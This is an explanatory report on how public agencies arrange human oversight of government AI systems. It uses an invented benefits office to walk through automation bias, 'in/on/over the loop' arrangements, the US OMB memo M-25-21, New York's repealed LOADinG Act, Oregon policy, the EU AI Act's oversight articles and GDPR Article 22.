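# Human Oversight of Government AI Systems, in Development and in Use

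## What human oversight of a government AI system involves

Human oversight of a government AI system consists of arrangements that let named people understand, check, correct and stop a system that a public agency uses or is preparing to use. Most governments now need such arrangements. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed 36 member governments for *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) and found AI in use in 35 of them, most often in internal office work (31 countries) and public services (27). The survey left out the United States, where each federal agency keeps an inventory of its AI systems. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventories. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, the federal term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with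 significant effects.

Much of this AI does one of a few jobs. Scoring systems give each person or case a number or a category. In 2017, Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed one that classed suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Face-matching systems compare a photograph with stored images and return likely matches, for instance at a border. Document-reading systems extract facts from forms, letters and medical records. Chatbots answer questions from the public. According to the OECD, Iceland's chatbot, Askur, deals with 90% of citizens' correspondence. The harm from a mistake can range from a wasted trip, when a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, to the loss of liberty or income, when a risk score is wrong.

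A public agency usually owes people more care over such mistakes than a firm does. Someone who needs a passport or a disability benefit can't go elsewhere, as a shop's customer can, and the law lets the agency refuse them. *The urban right to AI* (2026) notes that residents often cannot opt out of city services, and the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) concludes that government should meet a higher standard because it exercises public power. Many rules of human rights and administrative law exist to protect people against the state, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out. They still apply when an official relies on a computer, so an agency must usually give reasons for a decision and hear an appeal against it.

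AI can make both duties harder to meet. Staff can trace an odd result from an ordinary database step by step, but Brookings notes that when an AI system suggests refusing someone a benefit, the reasoning may be hard to explain or even reproduce. An applicant can hardly appeal a refusal that nobody can explain. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a US district court that found this kind of lack of transparency posed an unacceptable risk of wrongful deprivation.

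Some scholars think the contrast with firms is overdrawn. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that employers, landlords and lenders also hold power over people's lives, and that laws against discrimination make them answerable to the public for how they use it. That is a reason to expect more of those firms, but it doesn't reduce what an agency owes. Firms also still differ from agencies in that a refused borrower can usually try another lender.

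### A worked example: the benefits office

In this invented example, an office receives 10,000 applications a month. An AI model reads them all and flags 1,000 for refusal, but 200 of the flagged applicants do qualify. If the office refused every flagged application, it would wrongly turn away 200 people a month, or 2,400 a year.

The model's supplier could truthfully advertise that it wrongly flags only 2% of applications (200 of 10,000). But the reviewer, the official who checks an AI output and can accept, change or reject it, sees only the 1,000 flagged applications, and one in five of those (200) is wrongly flagged. The office also can't learn from these checks whether the model let through any of the other 9,000 applications by mistake.

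### What counts as oversight

In the summer of 2025, researchers in computing, psychology, law and philosophy met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to define human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting working definition, which describes human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. Their oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

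The word "deliberate" is important in that definition. The agency has to assign people to oversight, train them and tell each of them which part they are responsible for, rather than rely on staff who happen to be near the system.

According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer monitoring a system must have the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. A reviewer in the benefits office who sees only the word "refuse" lacks the information, and one who has the whole file, spread over thirty screens, may miss the payslip that proves the model wrong. To intervene, the overseer also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action has to be feasible in the time available. The reviewer's authority is mainly formal if overturning a refusal takes a two-page justification and accepting one takes a click.

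Meaningful human review requires a reviewer with the training, information, time and authority to change the outcome. The seminar paper warns that without these conditions, there is an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Legal definitions vary by country, and some require less.

### In, on and over the loop

Officials often describe oversight by where a person stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data and produces a result.

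**Human in the loop** means that a person must approve each output before it takes effect. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares this person to a gate, because no decision is made without them. Durham's risk tool worked this way. It assigned each suspect a risk category, and an officer decided what happened to them. Such review takes staff time. At the benefits office, each ten minutes of review per flagged file adds about 167 hours of work a month, roughly one full-time official.

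Some officials doubt that their agencies can afford human review. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called a human in the loop "untenable" after staffing and contract cuts. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, wanted to keep people in the loop. Rojas gave no cost figures, and he runs IT and security rather than benefit claims, so his remark is better evidence of the pressure on agencies than of what case review costs. *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which handles claims, said in July 2026 that AI would not replace its human claims processors. A member of Congress said that some of those employees were getting incorrect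 information from the AI tools.

**Human on the loop** means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux compare this arrangement to a switch. In Rojas's alternative, for example, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) would work with minimal privileges on a well-protected network, while staff continuously monitored them and received their reports. This saves time on approvals, but some of that time goes to monitoring, and people are bad at staying vigilant when little happens. Baum and Laux add that someone who no longer takes part in the work loses the familiarity that would help them notice a fault.

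A reviewer's screen can look the same whether the system needs approval before it acts (a gate) or acts unless someone stops it (a switch). The difference shows when reviewers are absent. If a benefits office holds each refusal until a reviewer signs it, and half the reviewers fall ill, applicants wait longer. If refusals instead go out after five days unless a reviewer objects, the same absences mean that wrong refusals go out unchecked. Anyone judging an agency's claim to have a human in the loop can start by asking what happens to a case when nobody looks at it.

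**Human over the loop** means that people set the system's aims and limits and review its results in aggregate. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in bulk, drawing on each school's past results. According to the EDPS paper, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. This kind of oversight takes little work per case, but it cannot correct errors in individual decisions before they take effect. The people affected bear much of the burden, through appeals and delay. In the benefits office, 200 people a month would have to find out for themselves that their refusal was wrong.

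These labels are not standard. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which Singapore's data protection commission (PDPC) issued in 2020, treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing. Baum and Laux count both later review and limits set in advance as forms of "on the loop". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the whole metaphor because "human in the loop" implies safety while hiding what the human does. The objection is fair, and the remedy is to write down what the person sees, when they see it and what they can change.

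The PDPC framework suggests choosing between the arrangements by considering how severe a harm would be, how probable it is, and whether it could be reversed. A wrongful refusal of benefits is severe for someone with no savings, and in the example it happens in one flag out of five. That points to having a person approve each refusal.

### Automation bias

Having a person approve each case protects applicants only if that person actually judges the case. Reviewers may instead show automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. Durham's officers had the final say, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. Officials defer partly because they trust a system that seems more expert than they are, and partly because they fear that a mistake will be harder to defend if they overrode the system than if they followed it.

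The benefits office's figures also give reviewers a reason to accept flags without checking them. A reviewer who accepts every flag unread will be right 800 times in 1,000. Most days, reviewers see confirmation that the model is sound, while the 200 mistakes may surface only months later, when someone else hears an appeal. Experiments with reviewers, including professionals, support the concern that people defer too readily to these systems. The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the agency treat the system as if it were deciding by itself and set up oversight to match.

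### Three jobs that agencies confuse

Oversight covers checking single cases, monitoring the whole system, and deciding whether the system should exist. These three jobs call for different people.

A reviewer checking a single file can correct a wrong refusal but is unlikely to notice that, say, most of the month's 200 wrong flags fall on people with irregular earnings. Finding and fixing that pattern takes someone with the totals, the skill to analyse them and a way to get the model changed. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns and leads to redesign or retraining. They add a compliance layer that enforces legal and contractual duties.

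Somebody more senior than the reviewers should decide whether the office uses a model to recommend refusals at all. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) distinguishes the "practical" decision-maker, who uses the system's prediction to settle a case, from the "strategic" one, such as a politician or regulator, who oversees the system's development and deployment. If the strategic decision-maker rules out the model, nobody needs to review its recommendations. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a design fault and should stay out of service until the fault is fixed. An office that must overturn one flag in five should consider withdrawing the system for repair before it hires more reviewers.

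An agency that treats these jobs as one tends to cite its caseworkers as proof of oversight, but the caseworkers may be correcting the same error every week with nobody to report it to. Baum and Laux also see a conflict of roles, because a person whose approval keeps the process running is part of that process and so is badly placed to supervise it. Where one official has to do both, they recommend an independent overseer at a higher level.

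### From proposal to retirement

Different people do these jobs at different stages of a system's life. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes a part for people throughout, from defining requirements to holding the final override. A system counts as in development until it is approved for regular use, whether the agency is planning, buying, building, testing or piloting it. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the US federal AI uses with a recorded stage were at the pilot stage or earlier.

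The invented benefits office could divide responsibility like this:

| Stage | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The benefits division states the problem, the case for using AI and who could suffer from errors | Head of the benefits division, who becomes the system's owner |
| Buying or building | The office writes requirements; developers choose data and train the model | Owner for the requirements; supplier or in-house development lead for the model |
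| Testing | Testers run the model on past applications with known correct outcomes | A test lead from outside the project |
| Pilot | Reviewers try the model on a limited number of real applications | Owner, with a named pilot manager |
| Regular use | The model flags applications every month | Reviewers for single cases; a system monitor for overall results; owner for whether use continues |
| Retirement | The office switches the model off and keeps the records that open appeals need | Owner, with the records manager |

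A system moves from one stage to the next only after a stage check, in which a named official decides whether it may proceed. In this office that official is the director, who has no stake in the project's timetable. Many governments do not routinely make such checks. Only 14 of the 36 countries in the OECD survey require a risk assessment before a system goes into use, and 11 audit systems afterwards.

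Suppliers complicate the division. According to Brookings, contractors were involved in developing 72% of deployed US federal AI uses whose developer is on record. The supplier may be the only party that knows how the model works, but the agency issues refusals and answers appeals. The agency therefore has to use the contract to secure test results, records and notice of changes to the system, while it still has bargaining power.

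A system goes through the stages more than once. An update can change how the model behaves and make the reviewers' training obsolete, so the EDPS checklist has agencies reassess their oversight whenever they update the system. Retirement is easy to neglect because nobody has a reason to bring it up while the system seems to work. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* suggests a sunset clause for public systems that make decisions about people. Under such a clause, the model's approval expires on a set date, and the owner has to make the case for it again.

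## Finding the requirement that applies in the United States

In the United States, an agency's duty to oversee an AI system depends on who runs the system and what they use its output for. Federal agencies follow a White House memorandum. State agencies follow their own state's statutes and technology policies. In New York, these have changed so often that some websites still show a requirement as law even though it never took effect.

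### The federal test for high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* in April 2025. This memorandum, known by its number, M-25-21, covers AI that an agency develops, buys or uses, or that someone else runs on its behalf. It excludes national security systems, and intelligence agencies need not follow its safeguards for high-impact AI. It also excludes software that only follows rules people have written, such as a program that refuses every applicant above a fixed income limit.

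The safeguards apply only to high-impact AI. OMB defines AI as high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision that has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on, for example, someone's civil rights, health, safety or access to government services.

It is usually easy to tell whether the effect is significant, because OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients, hiring and firing federal staff, and deciding applications for critical benefits. An agency can still conclude that a listed use falls outside the definition, but an official must then explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

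"Principal basis" causes more trouble. OMB doesn't define the phrase, and it accepts that AI can play some part in a decision, such as one about benefits, without being a principal basis for it. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies ruled out 110 uses that belonged to a listed category, and many gave the reason that the AI wasn't a principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventories for Brookings, called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

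Suppose that the invented benefits office is a federal agency, and a manager argues that the model's flags are not a principal basis for its decisions because a reviewer decides each case. That argument is weak, because OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and the phrase "*a* principal basis" allows for more than one. The manager would also be using the reviewers as a reason to avoid the rule that requires them. If reviewers accept nearly every flag, most refusals rest on the model. The case for an exemption would be stronger if reviewers decided each application from the file before they saw the flag.

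### The seven minimum practices

For each high-impact use, the agency must do seven things:

1. Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects the results expected in real use. An agency that can't see the code, model or data must find another way, such as querying the service and studying its answers.
2. Complete an impact assessment before deployment. It covers the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who took no part in development reviews it, and an official signs to accept the risk.
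3. Monitor the system in use, with periodic human review where feasible, for harmful effects and for changes in the system, its data or its setting.
4. Train and assess the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight, intervention and accountability.
6. Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public comment on the system, where appropriate, and use what they say.

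Much of this list predates the memo. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compared M-25-21 with the 2024 memo it replaced and found that OMB kept the training and human oversight duties but dropped a duty to give the public plain-language notice of AI systems and a right to opt out of some of them.

### What the oversight wording leaves open

Under the fifth practice, agencies "must ensure human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases." The practice also calls for "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm", but only when this is practicable and consistent with the agency's existing practices.

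OMB does not explain what makes oversight "suitable". The word "intervention" implies that somebody can change the outcome, but the memo does not specify how much time a reviewer must have or what they must be able to see. OMB also does not require a human in the loop. Its example is an automatic safety mechanism that has to act immediately, which makes waiting for a person's approval impracticable. An agency using such a mechanism must still decide who oversees it and who is accountable for it.

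The training duty is more specific. Agencies must ensure "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight for operators of AI", so that operators can interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should cover the particular system and how the agency uses it. A general course on AI would not meet that standard for the benefits office's reviewers. They need to know, for instance, that one flag in five is wrong and which kinds of cases the model gets wrong.

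OMB lists human oversight and appeals as separate practices and notes that each practice serves an independent purpose, so an agency's appeals process is not a substitute for human oversight. An appeal also starts only after the agency has made its decision, and only if the applicant asks for one.

Applicants can't enforce M-25-21 directly, because the memo creates no rights for the public. If the benefits office wrongly refuses someone, that person has to rely on other law, such as the statute that created the benefit. Pressure on agencies to follow the memo comes from OMB's reviews and from the information they must publish.

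### Waivers and the duty to stop

A chief AI officer can waive any of the seven practices, including human oversight, for a particular system. The officer must first determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its setting, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision. They must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary with the reasons.

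The second ground could be interpreted too broadly. If half the benefits office's reviewers left, its chief AI officer might argue that reviewing every flag had become an "unacceptable impediment", a phrase OMB has not defined either. Waiver procedures also vary between agencies. Langevin found that the Department of Homeland Security had a waiver process with written risk assessments and annual re-evaluation, while a small agency that supervises offenders in the community was still writing its policy.

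If a high-impact system does not meet the minimum practices and has no waiver, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This duty covers only the AI function, so the benefits office could switch off the flags and keep its case-management software. Pilots are exempt under certain conditions. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had the practices in place.

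### How agencies stood after the deadline

The 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories make up about 12% of all uses listed. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) warns that a search for the words "high-impact" will also pick up the 110 uses that agencies decided were not high-impact, for a total of 555. Not all of the 445 had to comply by April, because the inventories include systems that agencies had not yet deployed.

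The trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in every compliance field for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. The department had moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Department of Labor, which listed one high-impact use, said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements.

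Elsewhere, the inventories didn't always match what agencies told the outlet. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed monitoring procedures still in progress and no completed independent review. The State Department's inventory had no information about an appeals process for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements.

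Some agencies instead changed how they classified their systems. The Department of Energy reclassified two deployed uses, both Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may well be right, since an office assistant is seldom a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But they make a fall in the number of high-impact uses poor evidence that agencies have stopped using risky systems.

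The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security had neither posted an updated inventory nor replied. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. It uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs during law enforcement operations.

FedScoop described only one waiver in use. The Department of Energy had waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it classed the tool as not high-impact. Most agencies' inventories did not mention waivers, so the true number may be higher. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), OMB tells agencies to provide information about the waivers they grant. Under M-25-21, an agency with no active waivers must say so publicly, so if an agency publishes nothing about waivers,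 its reporting is incomplete and an outsider can ask why.

OMB replaced the 2024 memo after about a year, so anyone who relies on M-25-21 should check OMB's current list of memoranda for a later change.

### New York's technology policy

New York's rules for state agencies come from an executive policy and a statute. The January 2024 version of the policy, NYS-P24-001, NYS Office of Information Technology Services' *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), required staff to make the final decision whenever it affected the public. It also stated, "Automated final decision systems are not permitted." On paper, this is stricter than M-25-21 because a person must make every such decision.

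The January 2024 text had weak points. It required "appropriate staff" to make the decisions but did not define "appropriate". An agency could request an exception if it needed to deviate "to support a business function". The policy's appendix also listed as an acceptable use a secure, well-tested AI system that automates processes with periodic auditing. An agency could read that example as permitting the kind of system the main text bans, at least until someone challenged that reading.

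The technology office has since revised the policy twice, in March 2025 and June 2026. In a newspaper article reproduced in NYPPL's *New York State needs better oversight of government Artificial Intelligence [AI] systems* (2025), State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli described the first revision as requiring a human to oversee AI decisions that affect the public. That could mean the same ban or something looser, since a person can oversee decisions without making them.

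Zou (2026) reports in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* that the second revision left agencies to assess the risks of their AI tools largely on their own, and removed a provision under which some agencies would have done so jointly with the technology office. Zou does not discuss the ban on automated final decisions, so an official who wants to rely on it would need to get the June 2026 text from the technology office and check that the ban is still there.

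Agencies also have to recognise that the policy applies to them. It covers AI that could "directly impact the public". Zou reports that only 13 of roughly 100 state agencies listed any such system in the first inventory, for a total of 19 programs. The Department of Motor Vehicles left out the face-matching technology it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. Langevin told Zou that agencies could reasonably disagree about whether the policy covers internal tools, such as one that flags cases for investigation. The benefits office's model is such a tool, but it would be covered because the 2024 policy lists decisions on eligibility for government benefits among its examples.

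### The LOADinG Act

New York State Assembly's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act (LOADinG Act)* (2024) set out more carefully what a reviewer must be able to do. It defined meaningful human review as "review, oversight and control of the automated decision-making process" by at least one person. That person had to "understand the risks, limitations, and functionality of" the system, be trained to use it, and have "the authority to intervene or alter the decision under review", including the power to approve, deny or modify the system's recommendation.

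This definition clarifies much of what OMB's "suitable" leaves open. A benefits reviewer would not meet it if they could only accept a flag or pass it to a supervisor, or if they had never learned where the model goes wrong. However, the definition does not require that reviewers have time or access to the applicant's file, and an agency that borrows the wording should add both requirements.

The 2024 act barred state agencies from buying or using an automated system without such review if the system helped to deliver public benefits or materially affected people's rights, safety or welfare. An agency would therefore have had to plan the review before it signed a contract. Someone responsible for the review had to sign an impact assessment.

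None of this ever bound an agency. The legislature and governor enacted the requirement twice and repealed it twice, each time before it took effect:

| Enacted | What happened to human review | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | The act made it a condition of using or buying covered systems | Due to apply from December 2025 |
| February 2025 | An amendment deleted the condition and the definition | Came ten months before the condition was due to apply |
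| December 2025 | A new act restored the definition and mentioned review in a clause on impact assessments | Due to apply from December 2026 |
| February 2026 | An amendment repealed the whole article | Came ten months before the article was due to apply |

The first repeal, New York State Assembly's *New York Assembly Bill A00433* (2025), also removed the impact assessments. It instead required agencies to publish a list of the automated tools they use for employment decisions, such as hiring and dismissal, and required the technology office to keep an AI inventory.

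The restoration was only partial. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025) extended the rules to local government but did not bring back the ban on using a system without review. It required impact assessments for tools "permitted under" another section "with continued and operational meaningful human review", but that section dealt only with publishing a list of tools. A court might have read a duty of review into the clause, but New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026) repealed the article.

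Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* explains how a governor can sign a law and undo it two months later. New York governors often sign a bill after privately agreeing with legislative leaders on a second bill to amend it. Governor Kathy Hochul has amended about one in seven bills this way. The sponsor's memorandum for the first bill amending the LOADinG Act cited concerns that some provisions were unnecessarily burdensome, but the negotiations left little public record, so it is hard to judge how strong those concerns were.

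The act also protects public employees' jobs, and those protections survived both repeals. They prevent agencies from using AI systems to displace employees or take over duties that employees now perform. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, argues that this blocks most of the savings AI could bring. Its account of human review matches the text of the four acts, but it makes two errors elsewhere. It puts 14 months between the last two acts, although they were two months apart, and it lists community colleges as newly covered in 2026, although the 2025 act already named them.

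The institute's claim that the law stops AI from doing almost any task civil servants now do is too broad. The protections apply only to AI that directly affects the public, and they exempt basic automation, as the institute later acknowledges. The harm it describes is mainly a prediction so far, because it found no formal disputes under the law, though it notes that such cases can take a year or more to become public.

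The job protections do not replace a review requirement. If caseworkers now decide benefit claims, the law may stop a New York agency from giving that duty to a model, but it does not ensure that those caseworkers have the training, time or authority to disagree with the model's advice.

A web search can easily turn up the repealed text. Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 402* shows the 2024 requirement in full, with a note that it takes effect on 21 December 2025. Only the dates at the foot of the page show that the copy dates from January 2025. Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 501* shows definitions from the article that the legislature repealed in 2026. The current section 402 requires only the list of employment tools. It is on the legislature's site as New York State Senate's *Disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools used by state agencies*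 (2026).

### A rule in force in Oregon

Oregon has a current requirement, although it too is an executive policy rather than a statute. The policy, which took effect on 16 June 2026, requires agencies to deliberately build human oversight into both "AI adoption and day-to-day use" and to make clear who governs each system and who makes the decisions (State of Oregon, 2026). It also prohibits replacing subject matter expertise with AI.

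Because the policy refers to adoption, an Oregon agency should arrange oversight while it is still choosing and introducing a system. But this wording is among the policy's general principles and sets no test for what a reviewer must know or be able to change. An Oregon benefits office would have to write that test itself, and New York's repealed definition is a good place to start.

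## Finding the requirement that applies in Europe, Canada and Australia

Two laws cover human oversight at public agencies in the European Union. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out what the overseers of certain systems must be able to do, but those duties do not start until December 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and restricts decisions about people that a computer makes alone. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and rewrote the rules on these decisions in 2025. Federal agencies in Canada and Australia follow executive policies, as Oregon's agencies do.

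### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. For most agencies, these are systems intended for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as assessing whether someone is likely to reoffend, helping to examine asylum applications, or evaluating whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits. The invented benefits office's model is intended for one of the listed uses.

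The EU classifies an AI system by what it is for, whereas US federal agencies have to consider how much a decision rests on the AI's output. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) says that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a legal blog post from Data Protection Report, likewise says "There is NO human-in-the-loop exemption". A manager at the benefits office therefore couldn't avoid the rules by pointing out that a reviewer decides each case.

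The Act exempts some systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, or that improve something a person has already finished. The role people play can help show that a system's task is this limited. But the exemption doesn't cover profiling, which means automatically evaluating personal matters such as someone's finances, and the benefits model does this. Splitting the model into one module that reads payslips, another that estimates income and a third that raises flags wouldn't help. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the modules would count as one system because together they influence the decision. The guidelines won't be binding even in final form, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

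The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. An agency that builds its own model is both. An agency can also become a provider by accident if it changes a product's intended purpose. If the benefits office used a general-purpose chatbot to assess claims, for example, it would take on the provider's duties.

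### What Article 14 requires, clause by clause

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight, and the European Commission's online guide gives the text as of 27 July 2026 on its page *Article 14*. The first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The third requires the provider to build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Before signing a contract, an agency should ask for a list of any measures its own staff will have to carry out.

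The fourth paragraph has the most practical content. The system must reach the deployer in a form that enables overseers to do five things:

1. Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, particularly if the system gives recommendations for people to decide on.
3. Interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available.
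4. Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene in the system's operation or stop it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. In the benefits office, a safe state would be one in which unfinished applications go to caseworkers and nobody receives an automatic refusal.

This is far more specific than OMB's requirement of "suitable" oversight, but it has gaps. The provider must *enable* the overseer to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could deliver a clear screen with a working override button to an agency that then gives its reviewers a minute per file. The clause on automation bias is the weakest of the five, because a reviewer can know about the bias and still give in to it. Article 14 does not set a detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers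 must catch.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guide to the article, *Human oversight guideline*, and the Commission has to issue guidelines on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Providers that follow a "harmonised" standard will be presumed to comply with the requirement it covers. But according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, standards bodies had finished only one of these standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Providers therefore can't yet use a harmonised standard to show that their oversight features comply.

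### The two-person rule for biometric identification

The fifth paragraph applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second official who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match has a reason to agree.

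The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This is a large exception, because governments are most likely to use the technology in those fields. An agency can't decide for itself that requiring two people is disproportionate. It needs to identify the law that lifts the requirement.

Under Article 26, police who run recorded images through such a system after the event still may not rely on the match alone to make a decision that harms someone legally.

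### What the agency itself must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. An agency must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". "Support" could be read to include enough time and a manageable caseload, though the Act doesn't say so explicitly.

The agency must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national supervisor (the "market surveillance authority" in the Act). If the benefits office found that most wrong flags were for people with irregular earnings, it would have a strong reason to suspend the model.

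Several other duties produce records that an outsider can ask to see. The agency must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and it would be wise to keep them longer if appeals take longer. It must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Public authorities must also register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, and they may not use one that the provider hasn't registered.

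Article 27 requires public bodies to assess an AI system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists the assessment's contents, including the groups likely to be affected, the specific harms they face, how human oversight will work, and what the agency will do if the harms occur. The agency sends the results to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment when the facts change. Anyone checking whether oversight exists can compare the assessment with what reviewers do.

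### When the EU duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and older guides still give that date. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, days before the old deadline. The dates are now:

- **2 December 2027** for Annex III uses, including benefits decisions
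- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices
- **2 August 2030** for public-sector systems already in service when the rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly before then

The last date creates odd incentives. A benefits office that starts using its model in November 2027 could have until August 2030 to comply, while one that waits until January 2028 must comply from the first day. Because a significant design change ends the extra time, an office that thoroughly rebuilds a faulty model must meet the full duties sooner than one that leaves it alone.

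One training duty already applies, but the same amendment weakened it. Agencies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support its development, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26's stricter requirement that overseers be competent and trained is unchanged and will take effect with the other high-risk rules.

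EU member states set the penalties, and a clause reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* lets each one decide how far it can fine its own public authorities. The same failure could therefore lead to a fine in one country and none in another.

### The GDPR and the word "solely"

Until the high-risk rules apply, the GDPR is the main EU-wide law on automated decisions by public agencies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a refusal of benefits clearly does. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent, or authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. A benefits office would normally need such a law. Police work falls under a separate directive with a similar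 rule.

The word "solely" gives an agency a reason to claim that a human took part. If the benefits office sent out its 1,000 monthly refusals automatically, it would have to find a law that allowed this and provide the safeguards. If an official clicked "confirm" on each one, the office could argue that Article 22 didn't apply, even though the 200 people whom the model wrongly flagged would be no better off.

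Wilson and colleagues call such use of a human to make a system look safe "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They found the same incentive in a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. They also cite the researcher Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the resulting harm.

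They go a little too far in suggesting that the GDPR gives people no protection once a human is involved. An agency must still have a lawful basis for using personal data, keep the data accurate and let people see it. People lose only the specific protections for automated decisions, though that loss is serious.

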